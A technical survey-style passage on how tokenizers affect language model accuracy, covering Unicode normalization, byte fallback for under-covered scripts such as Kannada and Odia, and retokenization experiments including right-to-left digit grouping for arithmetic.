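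The clearest evidence on accuracy comes from Hindi. A dependency parser marks which word each word in a sentence depends on and labels the relation. Gorman and Pinter trained one on a Hindi corpus in which the ढ़ in words such as बाढ़ ("flood") was sometimes a single code point and sometimes had its nuqta stored separately. The parser got 87.09% of words right. When they normalized the training and test text with NFKC and changed nothing else, accuracy rose to 87.38%.

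That amounts to removing about one error in 44, with almost no extra work. But Gorman and Pinter report a single score for each condition, so it's hard to tell how much of the 0.29-point improvement might be chance. They also retrained the parser, so the experiment measures the benefit of consistent text throughout, not what happens when someone gives decomposed text to a finished model that learned mostly from composed text.

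Normalization can also do slight harm. van der Goot trained a simple statistical classifier to recognize 2,307 languages and repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data. Accuracy averaged 91.75% without normalization and 91.70% with NFC, and it was higher without normalization on all ten splits. The likely reason is that keyboards and other input methods differ in how they store letters, so the encoding is a small clue to the language. Few questions put to a language model depend on that clue.

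### Token counts for African languages

Longer sequences are another possible drawback. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compares token counts for translations of the same sentences in 20 African languages. With GPT-5's tokenizer, English took 1.22 tokens per word, Hausa 1.64, Yorùbá 2.26 and Amharic 8.97. Text in N'Ko, a West African script, took almost 11. Every language took more tokens per word than English with all 11 tokenizers in the main comparison, but the gap depended on the vocabulary. With Gemma 4's tokenizer, Amharic took only 3.04 tokens per word.

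All these figures are for text in NFC. Somide describes a plan to compare NFC with NFD in the Ethiopic and Arabic scripts but reports no numbers for it. Somide also suggests that inconsistent normalization could double the token count in scripts with many marks. Amharic would have been a poor test, because Ethiopic syllables have no canonical decomposition and so are the same in both forms. Yorùbá would be more informative. Its figure of 2.26 tokens per word is for clean text, and text like the original ÌròyìnSpeech file might well need more.

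Across 15 of these languages, Somide found essentially no correlation between the extra tokens and GPT-4o's accuracy on three benchmarks (r = 0.039). Amharic averaged 59.3% despite using more than seven times as many tokens per word as English, while Wolof, at about one and a half times, averaged 37.0%. The comparison can't rule out an effect within a language, since languages also differ in how much training text they have, but it does make token counts a weak basis for predicting how NFD would affect accuracy.

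### Optional marks are a different problem

Hebrew and Arabic readers normally do without vowel marks, which appear mainly in religious and teaching texts. Removing them also shortens the token sequence, often by much more than half, and it's easy to mistake this for normalization. Gorman and Pinter counted tokens for one sentence per language, with its marks and without them:

| Sentence | LLaMA | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
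|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 63 → 62 | 61 → 60 | 57 → 56 |
| Arabic | 62 → 28 | 47 → 12 | 77 → 26 |
| Hebrew | 98 → 42 | 58 → 20 | 42 → 17 |

(The 12 for Arabic is misleadingly low, because multilingual BERT replaced three of the unmarked words with its unknown token.)

NFC and NFD both keep the vowel marks, so neither would produce these savings. Removing the marks creates a different string with less information. Without them, the same Hebrew letters can mean "book" or "barber". Greek νόμος ("law") and νομός ("county") differ only in the position of the accent, so GreekBERT, which was trained on text without accents, can't distinguish them by spelling.

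Models can still do better without marks. Gorman and Pinter cite work by Buhnila (2025) in which BioMistral, a medical model, defined Romanian terms better without their diacritics, which Romanians often omit in everyday writing. The model also tended to write the marked form in brackets before giving the definition, so it had evidently connected the two spellings but still did worse with the marked one. In Gorman and Pinter's own tests of a translation system, an accent on the Russian word падают ("they fall") made the system translate it as "grow", while a related verb was wrong only when the accent was missing, so neither always adding accents nor always removing them would have fixed both errors.

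### Re-encoding and instructions

No published study appears to have measured how accurately a current large language model answers the same questions in NFC and in NFD. The Hindi parser and the language classifier are small systems trained from scratch, and the token counts don't measure accuracy. It is therefore unknown how much, if at all, decomposed text lowers a frontier model's accuracy. No one has shown that prompting fails to recover any lost accuracy, either.

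Converting the input to NFC removes any performance gap between the NFC and NFD versions of a question, whatever the model. If x and y are canonically equivalent, then NFC(x) = NFC(y), so the model receives the same tokens either way. The recovery share, which is the fraction of a loss that a remedy recovers, is therefore 100%. In Python, one function call does the conversion, `unicodedata.normalize("NFC", text)`.

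An instruction such as "treat separate accents as part of the letter" doesn't change the unfamiliar tokens, so it can help only if the model has already learned what they stand for. A large model may well have learned this for é, which is common, but may be less reliable with rarer letters or with Korean in separate jamo. Asking the model to rewrite the question in NFC before answering has the same weakness, because it must first read the decomposed version correctly.

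An evaluator should normalize the whole prompt after putting it together, because joining two normalized strings can produce an unnormalized one, for instance if the second begins with a combining mark. The evaluator should also normalize the reference answers, or the scoring program may mark a correct answer wrong because it is in the other form.

NFC makes the encoding consistent, but it does not always produce the form the model handles best. It probably does for French and Vietnamese, given how much online text is already in NFC. This is less certain for Hindi, because NFC splits letters that some training text may contain as single characters, and for Yorùbá, where even a carefully edited corpus was mostly unnormalized. In those languages, it would be worth trying the questions in more than one equivalent form, without otherwise changing the prompt, before concluding that the model doesn't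 know the answers.

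## Characters missing from the vocabulary

Normalization can give every copy of a word the same code points, but this doesn't help if the vocabulary has no tokens for them. A tokenizer can either replace a missing character with the unknown token (UNK) or spell it out in raw bytes, which is called byte fallback.

ಕನ್ನಡ is the name of Kannada, a language of southern India with its own script. The word has five code points, and each takes three bytes in UTF-8:

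E0 B2 95 · E0 B2 A8 · E0 B3 8D · E0 B2 A8 · E0 B2 A1

If the vocabulary contains none of these characters, byte fallback turns the word into fifteen tokens. A tokenizer that builds its vocabulary from bytes, like GPT-2's, may need fewer. If it has learned to merge the pair E0 B2, which occurs four times here, the total drops to eleven.

A BERT-style tokenizer with no Kannada letters in its vocabulary would replace the whole word ಕನ್ನಡ with one UNK token. The question "What does ಕನ್ನಡ mean?" would reach the model as "What does UNK mean?", and so would the same question about any other Kannada word. As with the two Python programs, the model can't recover which word the user typed, even with a different prompt or further training. Byte fallback preserves the word, since its fifteen bytes decode to the original text. Whether the model can interpret those bytes depends on its training, and some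 models work on bytes from the start.

### Three tokenizers on eleven scripts

Pramod (2026), in *Efficiency Measured in English*, compared three tokenizers on machine-translated sentences, 400 for each script. The paper describes its eleven scripts as Indic, though two of them are Latin and Perso-Arabic. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, has the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2, with 32,000 entries and byte fallback. Multilingual BERT and MuRIL, a smaller model with a vocabulary designed for Indian languages, use UNK. Seven of the scripts show the pattern:

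| Script | TinyLlama: coverage | TinyLlama: tokens per word | TinyLlama: byte tokens | Multilingual BERT: tokens per word | Multilingual BERT: UNK | MuRIL: tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 50% | 1.34 | 0.0% | 1.32 | 0.0% | 1.23 |
| Devanagari | 30% | 6.67 | 9.6% | 2.70 | 0.1% | 1.40 |
| Malayalam | 28% | 11.79 | 18.1% | 5.22 | 0.0% | 2.26 |
| Gujarati | 1% | 15.42 | 89.3% | 3.53 | 0.0% | 1.50 |
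| Odia | 0% | 18.02 | 93.6% | 1.10 | 87.9% | 1.59 |
| Telugu | 1% | 21.04 | 91.2% | 3.85 | 0.0% | 2.02 |
| Kannada | 2% | 22.60 | 89.4% | 4.32 | 0.0% | 1.75 |

Coverage is the share of a script's Unicode code points that the vocabulary contains. Latin reaches only 50% because Unicode includes many Latin letters that these sentences never use. Text in a script with no coverage should take about one token per byte, and Pramod checked this for Odia, a language of eastern India. Odia words average 18.1 bytes, and TinyLlama's tokenizer produced 18.02 tokens per word. The few tokens that were not bytes stood for spaces, digits and punctuation. The number of speakers doesn't explain which scripts the vocabulary covers, since Telugu has more speakers than Malayalam but far lower coverage.

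A language can have high fertility without much byte fallback. Malayalam takes almost twelve tokens per word in TinyLlama, but only 18% of them are bytes. The tokenizer's vocabulary evidently includes many Malayalam letters but few longer pieces.

Low fertility can be worse than high fertility when many of the tokens are UNK. Multilingual BERT averages 1.10 tokens per Odia word, its lowest fertility on any script, including Latin, but 87.9% of those tokens are UNK. A tokenizer that replaced every word with UNK would score a perfect 1. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026), a study of tokenizers for Nepali and other languages, gives the same warning about tokenizers that drop characters. The share of UNK tokens can also mislead on its own, because TinyLlama's is zero on every script, including Odia. Pramod therefore recommends reporting fertility together with the share of UNK or byte tokens.

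TinyLlama can take in 2,048 tokens at once, a limit known as its context window. Given each language's fertility (the average number of tokens per word), that is room for 1,528 English words or 91 Kannada words. These counts overstate the gap somewhat, because Kannada often needs fewer words to say the same thing. For example, the single word ಮನೆಯಲ್ಲಿ (*maneyalli*) means "in the house".

Pramod concludes that the vocabulary limits these models more than their size does. The figures support this for input length, since MuRIL has a fifth of TinyLlama's parameters and needs far fewer tokens. They don't show that it holds for accuracy, because Pramod measured only tokenizers. Pramod notes that the effect on task accuracy is a separate question. TinyLlama is also a small model with an old vocabulary.

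Bashlovkina, Matthews and colleagues (2023), in *SMILE*, measured accuracy with and without byte fallback, though only in English. They replaced the 256 rarest entries in T5's vocabulary with byte tokens and trained both versions on the same web text. After fine-tuning on eleven social media tasks, the average score was 62.39 with UNK and 63.26 with bytes. The difference is well above the roughly 0.14 points of variation they saw between repeated runs of a similar model. They suggest that the bytes helped with emoji and typos. When the vocabulary and the training text both came from social media, the score was 0.26 points lower with byte tokens. English text contains few characters missing from the vocabulary, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy a model would lose on a script that is missing entirely.

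### Larger vocabularies

Most recent vocabularies are several times the size of TinyLlama's, but they don't all cover the same scripts. Shravan (2026), in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, counted tokens per word in translations of the same 2,009 sentences:

| Tokenizer | Entries | English | Hindi | Kannada | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B | 262,000 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 2.56 | 1.97 |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 3.26 | 4.83 |
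| gpt-oss | 200,000 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 3.30 | 6.79 |
| Mistral's Tekken | 131,000 | 1.27 | 1.94 | 3.83 | 18.18 |
| Qwen 3 | 152,000 | 1.26 | 4.75 | 11.84 | 13.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 128,000 | 1.24 | 2.67 | 14.90 | 16.78 |

In English the six tokenizers are almost equal, while in Odia the highest figure is nine times the lowest. Tekken uses fewer than four tokens per word in Kannada but has no Odia tokens. In one 37-character Odia sentence, it broke 31 of the characters into fragments and produced 99 tokens. So an evaluator who finds that a model reads Kannada well can't assume that it reads Odia well.

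Shravan attributes the gap to BPE's reliance on frequency, because the text used to train a tokenizer often contains very little Odia. *BHARATI* (2026), which describes a series of tokenizers for seven Indian languages, supports this explanation. Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam stayed in byte fallback until the developers added text in those languages to the tokenizer's training data. The average across all seven languages then fell from about 10.6 tokens per word to 1.90.

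Most of the tokenizers in Shravan's comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and all are public, so the table doesn't cover the strongest closed models of 2026. Coverage has been improving at OpenAI, though. According to *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, Nepali took 10.97 tokens per word with GPT-2's tokenizer, 6.98 with GPT-4's and 2.32 with GPT-4o's.

Developers still enlarge vocabularies for these scripts. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes adding 32,000 entries to a recent open model's vocabulary, which lowered the average for eight Indian languages from 3.55 tokens per word to 2.18. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports the same averages for a tokenizer of the same size and also gives figures for each language. Kannada, for example, fell from 3.86 to 2.34. Even the original figures are far below TinyLlama's.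 Odia was not among the eight languages.

### How many scripts fall back to bytes

Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, surveyed 300 writing systems, living and extinct, using the tokenizers of GPT-4o, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Of the 281 scripts in the final count, 124 (44%) fall back to bytes in all four. But 99 of those have no Unicode code points, so nobody can type them into a model as text, and Fukui counts them as byte fallback by definition. Of the 182 scripts that Unicode does encode, 25 fall back to bytes in all four tokenizers. One of these is Adlam, which two teenagers in Guinea invented in the 1980s to write Fulani.

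An encoded script counts as byte fallback if every tokenizer uses more than 3.5 tokens per grapheme cluster (roughly, one visible character with any marks on it). Fukui chose this threshold because the scripts' tokens-per-cluster scores form two groups that meet at about 3.5. For 45 scripts, the scores come from running text, mostly translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Bible. For most of the others, Fukui gave the tokenizers a list of every letter in the script. Letter lists are a much cruder measure than running text, and the correlation between the two was only 0.51 on scripts where both were possible.

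The letter lists also make some cases impossible to detect. A three-byte letter can produce at most three tokens, so a script made of such letters stays below 3.5 even if the vocabulary contains none of it. Fukui's four examples of byte fallback (Adlam, Mende Kikakui, Nüshu and Tangut) all have four-byte letters. N'Ko, whose letters take two bytes, counts as recognized, although Somide found that it needs almost 11 tokens per word with GPT-5's tokenizer. The true number is therefore probably higher than 25. Two of the four tokenizers also ranked the scripts identically, which Fukui attributes to a shared vocabulary, so the survey is closer to a test of three tokenizers.

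### Long sequences and unfamiliar patterns

Byte fallback can harm a model by making sequences longer, giving it byte patterns that were rare in training, and letting it write bytes that don't form characters.

Longer sequences take more computation and fill the context window sooner. Current models often have windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a short exam question will fit in any script, but a long document may not. Somide's comparison of African languages showed that length alone is a poor guide to accuracy.

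The effect of rare patterns is harder to measure. The bytes in ಕನ್ನಡ are individually common, and E0 begins every letter of the main Indian scripts, including Devanagari. A model trained on a lot of Hindi as bytes will have seen E0 constantly, but it may rarely have seen E0 B2 95 or the longer sequences that make up Kannada words. The vector for E0 contains almost no information about which letter is coming, so the network has to combine three tokens to identify one letter and many more to identify a word.

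Researchers have mainly studied under-trained tokens as individual vocabulary entries. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents an automatic way to find them, but it leaves out tokens that contain only part of a character because they don't suit its verification prompts. A vocabulary that passes this test may still contain byte tokens that the model handles badly.

In *Bit-level BPE*, Moon, Hiraoka and Okazaki (2025) found a dense cluster of under-trained tokens among Llama 2's byte tokens. This doesn't show that Llama 2 has trouble with the bytes of Kannada, since some byte tokens are never used because their characters have their own tokens. For example, Llama 2's tokenizer has a token for the digit 9, so it never needs the token for byte 0x39.

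The vocabulary alone doesn't determine which tokens cause trouble, so an evaluator has to test each model. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Llama 2 models of different sizes shared only 1,070 glitch tokens, about a third of the total, even though they use the same tokenizer.

### Invalid output

UTF-8 restricts which bytes may follow each other. A byte such as E0 starts a three-byte character, and the next two bytes must come from the range 80 to BF. If a model writes E0 B2 and then starts a new character with another E0, the result is not valid UTF-8. Software may show a replacement mark or stop with an error.

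*UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) proves that any tokenizer with fragments of characters in its vocabulary can produce invalid text. It also shows that decoding tokens one at a time can give a different result from decoding them together. For example, a program that decodes the byte tokens E0, B2 and 95 separately gets three invalid pieces, but decoding them together gives ಕ. Garbled Kannada in a log may therefore come from the evaluator's software, even if the model wrote the right tokens.

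Very small models do make errors of this kind. In *Bit-level BPE*, translation models with 65 million parameters and Llama 2's tokenizer each produced 5,000 translations. The software could not decode 1,522 of the Korean translations, 136 of the Japanese and 33 of the Chinese. The Chinese figure is low only because 3,156 of the Chinese outputs were empty. The Chinese and Japanese models also translated poorly in general.

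Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, tracked the problem while training a larger model, with 355 million parameters. Its vocabulary had only 8,000 entries, so it often had to use bytes. They trained it on 80 billion tokens of Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English. Its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text, levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens, but the validity of its bytes took twice as long to level off. A model could therefore look ready on ordinary training curves while it was still learning to write valid characters.

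When the model received only the first two bytes of a common character, its output scored 96% for validity, a measure that gives partial credit for unfinished characters. Only 50% of the outputs were entirely valid, but that figure also counts outputs that stop in the middle of a character as invalid. The model did much worse on four-byte characters. Its training data contained only one, an emoji of two hearts, and when the model received only the first byte of an unfamiliar four-byte character, it wrote that emoji in all 43 trials.

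The model often wrote a valid but wrong character. In another test, it received a sentence up to the missing character, plus the character's first bytes, and completed the right character 60.3% of the time. Ten open models of up to nine billion parameters did worse on this test, and the newest were among the worst. Qwen 3.5 with nine billion parameters produced fully valid bytes in 89.8% of cases but the right character in 0.5%, while Llama 2 produced the right character in 33.1%. Moon, Oba and colleagues argue that a small vocabulary gives a model more training on bytes.

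That may be right, but it doesn't mean that Qwen 3.5 writes Chinese worse than Llama 2. The researchers chose characters missing from their own 8,000-entry vocabulary. Qwen 3.5's vocabulary is much larger and probably has whole tokens for many of those characters, so the model would rarely need to spell them in bytes outside the test. The result is more relevant to scripts that Qwen 3.5's vocabulary lacks, but the experiment covered only East Asian scripts.

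### What a prompt can change

If the tokenizer has replaced a word with UNK, the user can only supply the missing information in another form, for example by typing the word in Latin letters.

With byte fallback, no instruction can reduce the number of tokens in the original text, and examples in the prompt take up space as well. At TinyLlama's rate, a worked example of 15 Kannada words takes 339 tokens, so six examples leave 14 tokens of its context window for the question and the answer. The same window would hold about a hundred 15-word English examples. With Gemma 3's tokenizer, the Kannada example would take about 49 tokens, so 41 such examples would fit in a window of the same size.

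Examples may still be worth the space if the model has rarely seen the byte patterns. A prompt could list each Kannada letter and vowel sign next to its Latin equivalent. At about six tokens each, 60 entries would take about 360 tokens, which would fit even in TinyLlama's context window. The list wouldn't reveal the answer to a question about history or science, the way a dictionary could in a translation test. It would help only if the model could apply it to long runs of bytes, which a small model might not manage.

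The closest evidence is in *Beyond Perplexity*, where the 355-million-parameter model learned to write valid bytes earlier in training when it had a sentence to continue than when it had only the first bytes of a character. So context can help with the form of the output. But even with a sentence to continue, the model still got about 40% of the characters wrong at the end of training, and the researchers did not try instructions or worked examples. No one seems to have published a test of whether such prompts raise a model's accuracy on questions in a script that its vocabulary lacks.

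Constrained decoding prevents invalid output more reliably than prompting. It blocks any token that would break the rules of UTF-8, so the text is always valid, though the model may still choose the wrong character. In 51 of the failures, the model gave the correct bytes a higher total probability than the bytes it wrote, but missed them because it picked the most likely token at each step. Considering several continuations before choosing one might recover these answers without retraining, but Moon, Oba and colleagues left that experiment for later. A user can also ask for the answer in Latin letters if the scoring rule accepts a substitute, as with T5's missing braces.

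## The same string cut into different tokens

Normalizing or transliterating a question changes its characters. Retokenization leaves every character alone and changes only where the cuts between tokens fall. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, define the valid tokenizations of a string x, given a vocabulary V, as

T(x) = {t ∈ V* : decode(t) = x},

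which means every sequence of vocabulary entries that decodes to exactly x. The default segmentation is one member of this set.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vocabulary that contains the 26 letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The default for "revolution" is a single token, but re·v·ol·ution and r·e·v·o·l·u·t·i·o·n are also valid. There are nine valid tokenizations in all. One is the whole word, and the other eight come from choosing whether to keep or spell out each of "re", "ol" and "ution" (2 × 2 × 2). The sequence revol·ution is not valid, because "revol" isn't in the vocabulary.

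Retokenization changes the tokens but keeps the spelling, wording and meaning of the question the same, so any systematic change in the score must come from the tokens. Paraphrases and typos change both the tokens and the text. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tried both typos and retokenization on programming problems. The typos led to more correct programs, but it was impossible to tell how much of that came from the new tokens and how much from the altered wording.

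Most alternative cuts produce more tokens than the default, so experimenters have to separate the effect of length from the effect of unfamiliar tokens. They also need direct access to the model's input tokens, which commercial chat services don't usually give. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

### Twenty English benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 English benchmarks covering science, common sense, trivia and mathematics. In one condition they split the default tokens at random into smaller ones, and in another they cut the text into single characters. With random splits, Qwen-2.5-7B kept an average of 93.4% of its default score, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7%, and OLMo-2-7B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, kept 73.1%. With single characters, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively.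 On a set of Chinese exam questions, Qwen's score fell only from 77.8% to 74.2% when the text was cut into single characters.

This is surprisingly good for input that almost certainly never appeared in the models' training data. But the percentages are ratios of raw scores, which include lucky guesses. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with four options each, OLMo's score fell from 77.0% to 39.6%, or 51% of its original score. Guessing alone would give 25%. OLMo's lead over guessing fell from 52 points to 14.6, or 28% of the original lead.

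The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Qwen lost 16.8 points on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, but less than one point on a reading test that involves some arithmetic. All three models lost less when they wrote out a short answer than when they had to pick an option immediately. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model writing a longer answer benefits from its own recent output, which is in ordinary tokens.

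### Where the robustness comes from

Base models seem to do far worse. When Zheng and colleagues gave the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 instructions split into single-character tokens, the replies were nearly unreadable. One began "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement in replies appeared in the first stage of instruction tuning.

The base model could still read the input. When asked to repeat a word split into single-character tokens, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. Neither could reliably distinguish such a word from a real misspelling (48.2% and 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%). Zheng and colleagues therefore think both versions treat the unusual tokens as typos. The base model continues the text in the same style, including the typos, while the tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the user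 writes.

A further experiment supports this. Instruction-tuning a small Llama model without any markers between the instruction and the response reduced the share of common English words in its replies from 79% to 7%. An evaluator who gets garbled text from a base model shouldn't conclude that the model failed to understand the question.

Some of the robustness also develops before instruction tuning. Jain and colleagues followed OLMo-2-7B through its first phase of training and compared its internal states when the same prompt was cut into different tokens. The states grew more alike in every layer they examined except the last.

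### Grouping digits from the right

The default segmentation isn't always the best one. Zheng and colleagues found that splitting text into single characters raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 68.6% to 82.9% on describing what a piece of code does, and by about seven points on each of two tasks about letters. The largest gain was in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, and grouping them from the right instead raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%.

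One of their questions, with the answer added, shows the difference:

| | Grouped from the left (default) | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 849·207·991·3 | 8·492·079·913 |
| Second number | 487·727·848·2 | 4·877·278·482 |
| Sum | 133·693·583·95 | 13·369·358·395 |

Grouping from the right gives each token a fixed place value, as commas do in 8,492,079,913. The last group of the sum comes from 913 + 482 = 1,395, so the model writes 395 and carries 1. With grouping from the left, the last token of the sum is 95. The 5 comes from adding the last tokens, 3 and 2, but the 9 comes from the last digits of the tokens before them, 991 and 848. The model therefore has to combine two tokens from each number to get one token of the answer.

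The string, the instruction and the weights were the same in both conditions, so the default segmentation was lowering Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy under this instruction. The model can evidently add much better than 36.5% suggests. The same limit may not apply under other instructions, because Zheng and colleagues told the model to reply with only the result, which gave it no opportunity to rewrite the numbers before adding them.

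Retokenization can also appear to help just because the model gets more attempts. Jain and colleagues found programming problems that OLMo-2-7B solved only under unusual cuts, but they tried many cuts of each problem and counted it as solved if any one worked. When they instead kept the default cut and drew the same number of random answers, the model solved more problems overall. The default cut also did better when they compared the methods at an equal number of prompt tokens. The arithmetic result doesn't have this weakness, because one rule for grouping the digits applied to every question.

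### Asking the model to regroup the digits

In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) tested whether a prompt can regroup the digits. They used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which also groups digits in threes from the left. OpenAI's interface accepted only text, so they re-encoded the numbers with commas to force grouping from the right. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the model's accuracy at adding seven- to nine-digit numbers was 75.6% without commas and 97.8% with them.

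Other separators, such as # and $, worked about as well as commas when they grouped the digits from the right, so the gain doesn't seem to come from commas being familiar in large numbers. Commas that grouped the digits from the left, as in 830,208,0, did not help, although they added as many tokens. Extra spaces didn't help either, so the gain didn't come from giving the model more tokens to compute with.

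The errors followed a regular pattern. When the sum had as many digits as one of the numbers, accuracy was about the same with both groupings. When it had more digits than either number, as in the table above, accuracy with the default grouping fell to 8.25%. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits, which form the first token, were right and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries made little difference, so harder arithmetic alone doesn't explain the drop.

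(This pattern may not fully explain Llama's gain. Zheng and colleagues regrouped only the question, and their models generally wrote answers in default tokens. If Llama did so here, its answers were still in groups from the left.)

Singh and Strouse then left the commas out of the question and changed the solved examples so that each reply repeated the addition problem with commas before giving the answer. GPT-3.5 followed this procedure and did almost as well as when the question itself had commas, so the recovery share was close to 100%. Examples that put commas only in the answer helped much less. Repeating the problem matters because everything a model writes becomes part of its input for the next token, so GPT-3.5 had the numbers in the better grouping before it produced the answer.

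This counts as prompting, so GPT-3.5 had little or no tokenizer ceiling on these sums, as long as it could write something before answering. The same prompt would probably help Llama-3.1-8B, but nobody appears to have tried it. In evaluations that require an immediate answer, the loss remains.

Larger models depended less on the grouping. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 84.4% and 98.9%, and the gap narrowed further in the June version but widened again in GPT-4 Turbo. These models are now old, and current ones differ in how they tokenize numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models give each digit its own token, while gpt-oss and newer Llama models have tokens for every number of one to three digits. Retokenization therefore can't change how Qwen splits a number.

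The choice also changes what the model has to learn. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that a model with single-digit tokens only has to work out the next digit at each step, while a model with longer tokens must produce several digits at once. A test on one family of models is therefore weak evidence about another. Some developers have fixed the problem in the tokenizer itself. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a 400-billion-parameter open model whose tokenizer groups digits from the right, turning 1234567 into 1·234·567. They cite Singh and Strouse's result as the reason.

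### Twenty-seven languages

Ghosh and Jyothi ran a similar experiment in 27 languages, on six tasks and with three instruction-tuned models. They drew random cuts from the whole set T(x), so a new token could also cross the boundary between two default tokens.

| Model | Average relative loss, random cuts | Average relative loss, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
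| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost only 12.3% in the English tests by Zheng and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks and ways of sampling, so that comparison is rough, but the differences between languages within this study point the same way. They are clearest in a test that controls for length. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions with cuts that gave at most 5% more tokens than the default:

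| Language | Default | Different cuts, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0% | 87.9% |
| French | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| Chinese | 86.9% | 86.7% |
| German | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Hindi | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| Arabic | 78.3% | 73.0% |
| Hungarian | 78.9% | 71.1% |

English, French and Chinese lost almost nothing, while Arabic and Hungarian lost several points even though the input was hardly longer. Longer sequences can't explain those losses, so the unfamiliar tokens themselves must matter.

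Ghosh and Jyothi write that the gap "largely" persists across languages, which seems too strong. Averaged over the 24 languages in this test, accuracy fell from 78.3% to about 75.5%, a relative loss of 3.6%. The default scores appear to be Qwen3-8B's, and that model lost 8.5% on the same benchmark under unrestricted random cuts, so less than half of the loss remained. We can't attribute the whole difference to length, because a cut close in length to the default also tends to keep more of the default tokens.

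They also link the loss to fragmentation, their word for fertility. Among English questions that were equally likely to be right or wrong under the default cut, each additional token per word in that cut reduced the odds of a correct answer under random cuts to about a third. The estimated effect was nearly as strong in Chinese but much weaker in Italian and Basque. These comparisons are between questions in the same language and cover only four languages, so they don't establish that fertility explains why the loss is larger in some languages than in others. Vocabulary and the amount of training text also differ between languages, and Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they did not separate these causes.

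Zheng and colleagues conclude that models are less tied to their tokenizers than researchers had believed. The multilingual results don't overturn this, since even Llama kept about three quarters of its accuracy on input cut in ways it had hardly ever seen. But the claim holds best for English and a few other well-represented languages, so a developer who checks robustness only in English will overestimate it for Arabic or Hungarian. Size helps somewhat. Ghosh and Jyothi found that the relative loss on mathematics problems fell from 21.1% in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to 16.2% in one with 14 billion. They did not test any frontier model.

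### Languages that the test can't assess

Ghosh and Jyothi's main analysis of 27 languages excludes Armenian, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu because Qwen3's default segmentation already cuts their text almost into single characters, which leaves few other ways to cut it. A typical Gujarati sentence has only about 13 valid tokenizations with Qwen3's tokenizer, compared with about 10⁶⁰ with Gemma 3's.

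A separate analysis of seven of these languages shows why the exclusion matters. Random cuts lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the science questions only from 54.3% to 52.6% in Gujarati and from 42.7% to 41.0% in Telugu. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell further, from 65.6% to 53.8% in Bengali and from 56.7% to 44.6% in Kannada.

Qwen's losses were small mainly because the alternative tokenizations hardly differed from the default, so they are weak evidence of robustness. If long strings of tiny tokens hurt a model's performance in Gujarati, they also hurt it under the default tokenization, and retokenization can't reveal the damage because the vocabulary contains no better tokens. Retokenization is therefore least informative for the languages in which a tokenizer problem seems most likely. To detect such a problem, an evaluator would have to transliterate the questions or add new tokens to the model's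 vocabulary.

### Training and examples with varied cuts

Ghosh and Jyothi also tried to reduce the loss by light fine-tuning on 1,116 English science questions. In one version, the training data contained 30 copies of each question, all with the default cut. In the most successful version, the 30 copies had a wide range of cuts, from the default to single characters. The scores below are averages over all the languages:

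| Training | Default cut | Random cuts | Single characters | Relative loss, random cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% | 8.5% |
| 30 copies, default cut | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% | 9.4% |
| 30 copies, varied cuts | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% | 8.6% |

Training on varied cuts raised accuracy under every segmentation, even in languages that the training data didn't include, and it did better than training on the same number of default copies. But the relative loss in accuracy when the model didn't get its usual tokens was no smaller afterwards than before, although Ghosh and Jyothi call the method an effective remedy for sensitivity to tokenization. Training on default copies slightly increased that loss, and varied cuts only avoided the increase. Most of the improvement on default input also appeared with default copies alone.

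Steger and colleagues had much more success with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. After ordinary fine-tuning on English word puzzles, it scored 94.0% with default cuts and 29.8 points lower with random ones. Fine-tuning on varied cuts reduced the difference to about half a point without lowering accuracy on default cuts. They trained the model on 10,000 questions, each cut ten ways, and tested it on the same kind of puzzle in the same language. The multilingual study's training set was much smaller, and may have been too small to change how the model processes text.

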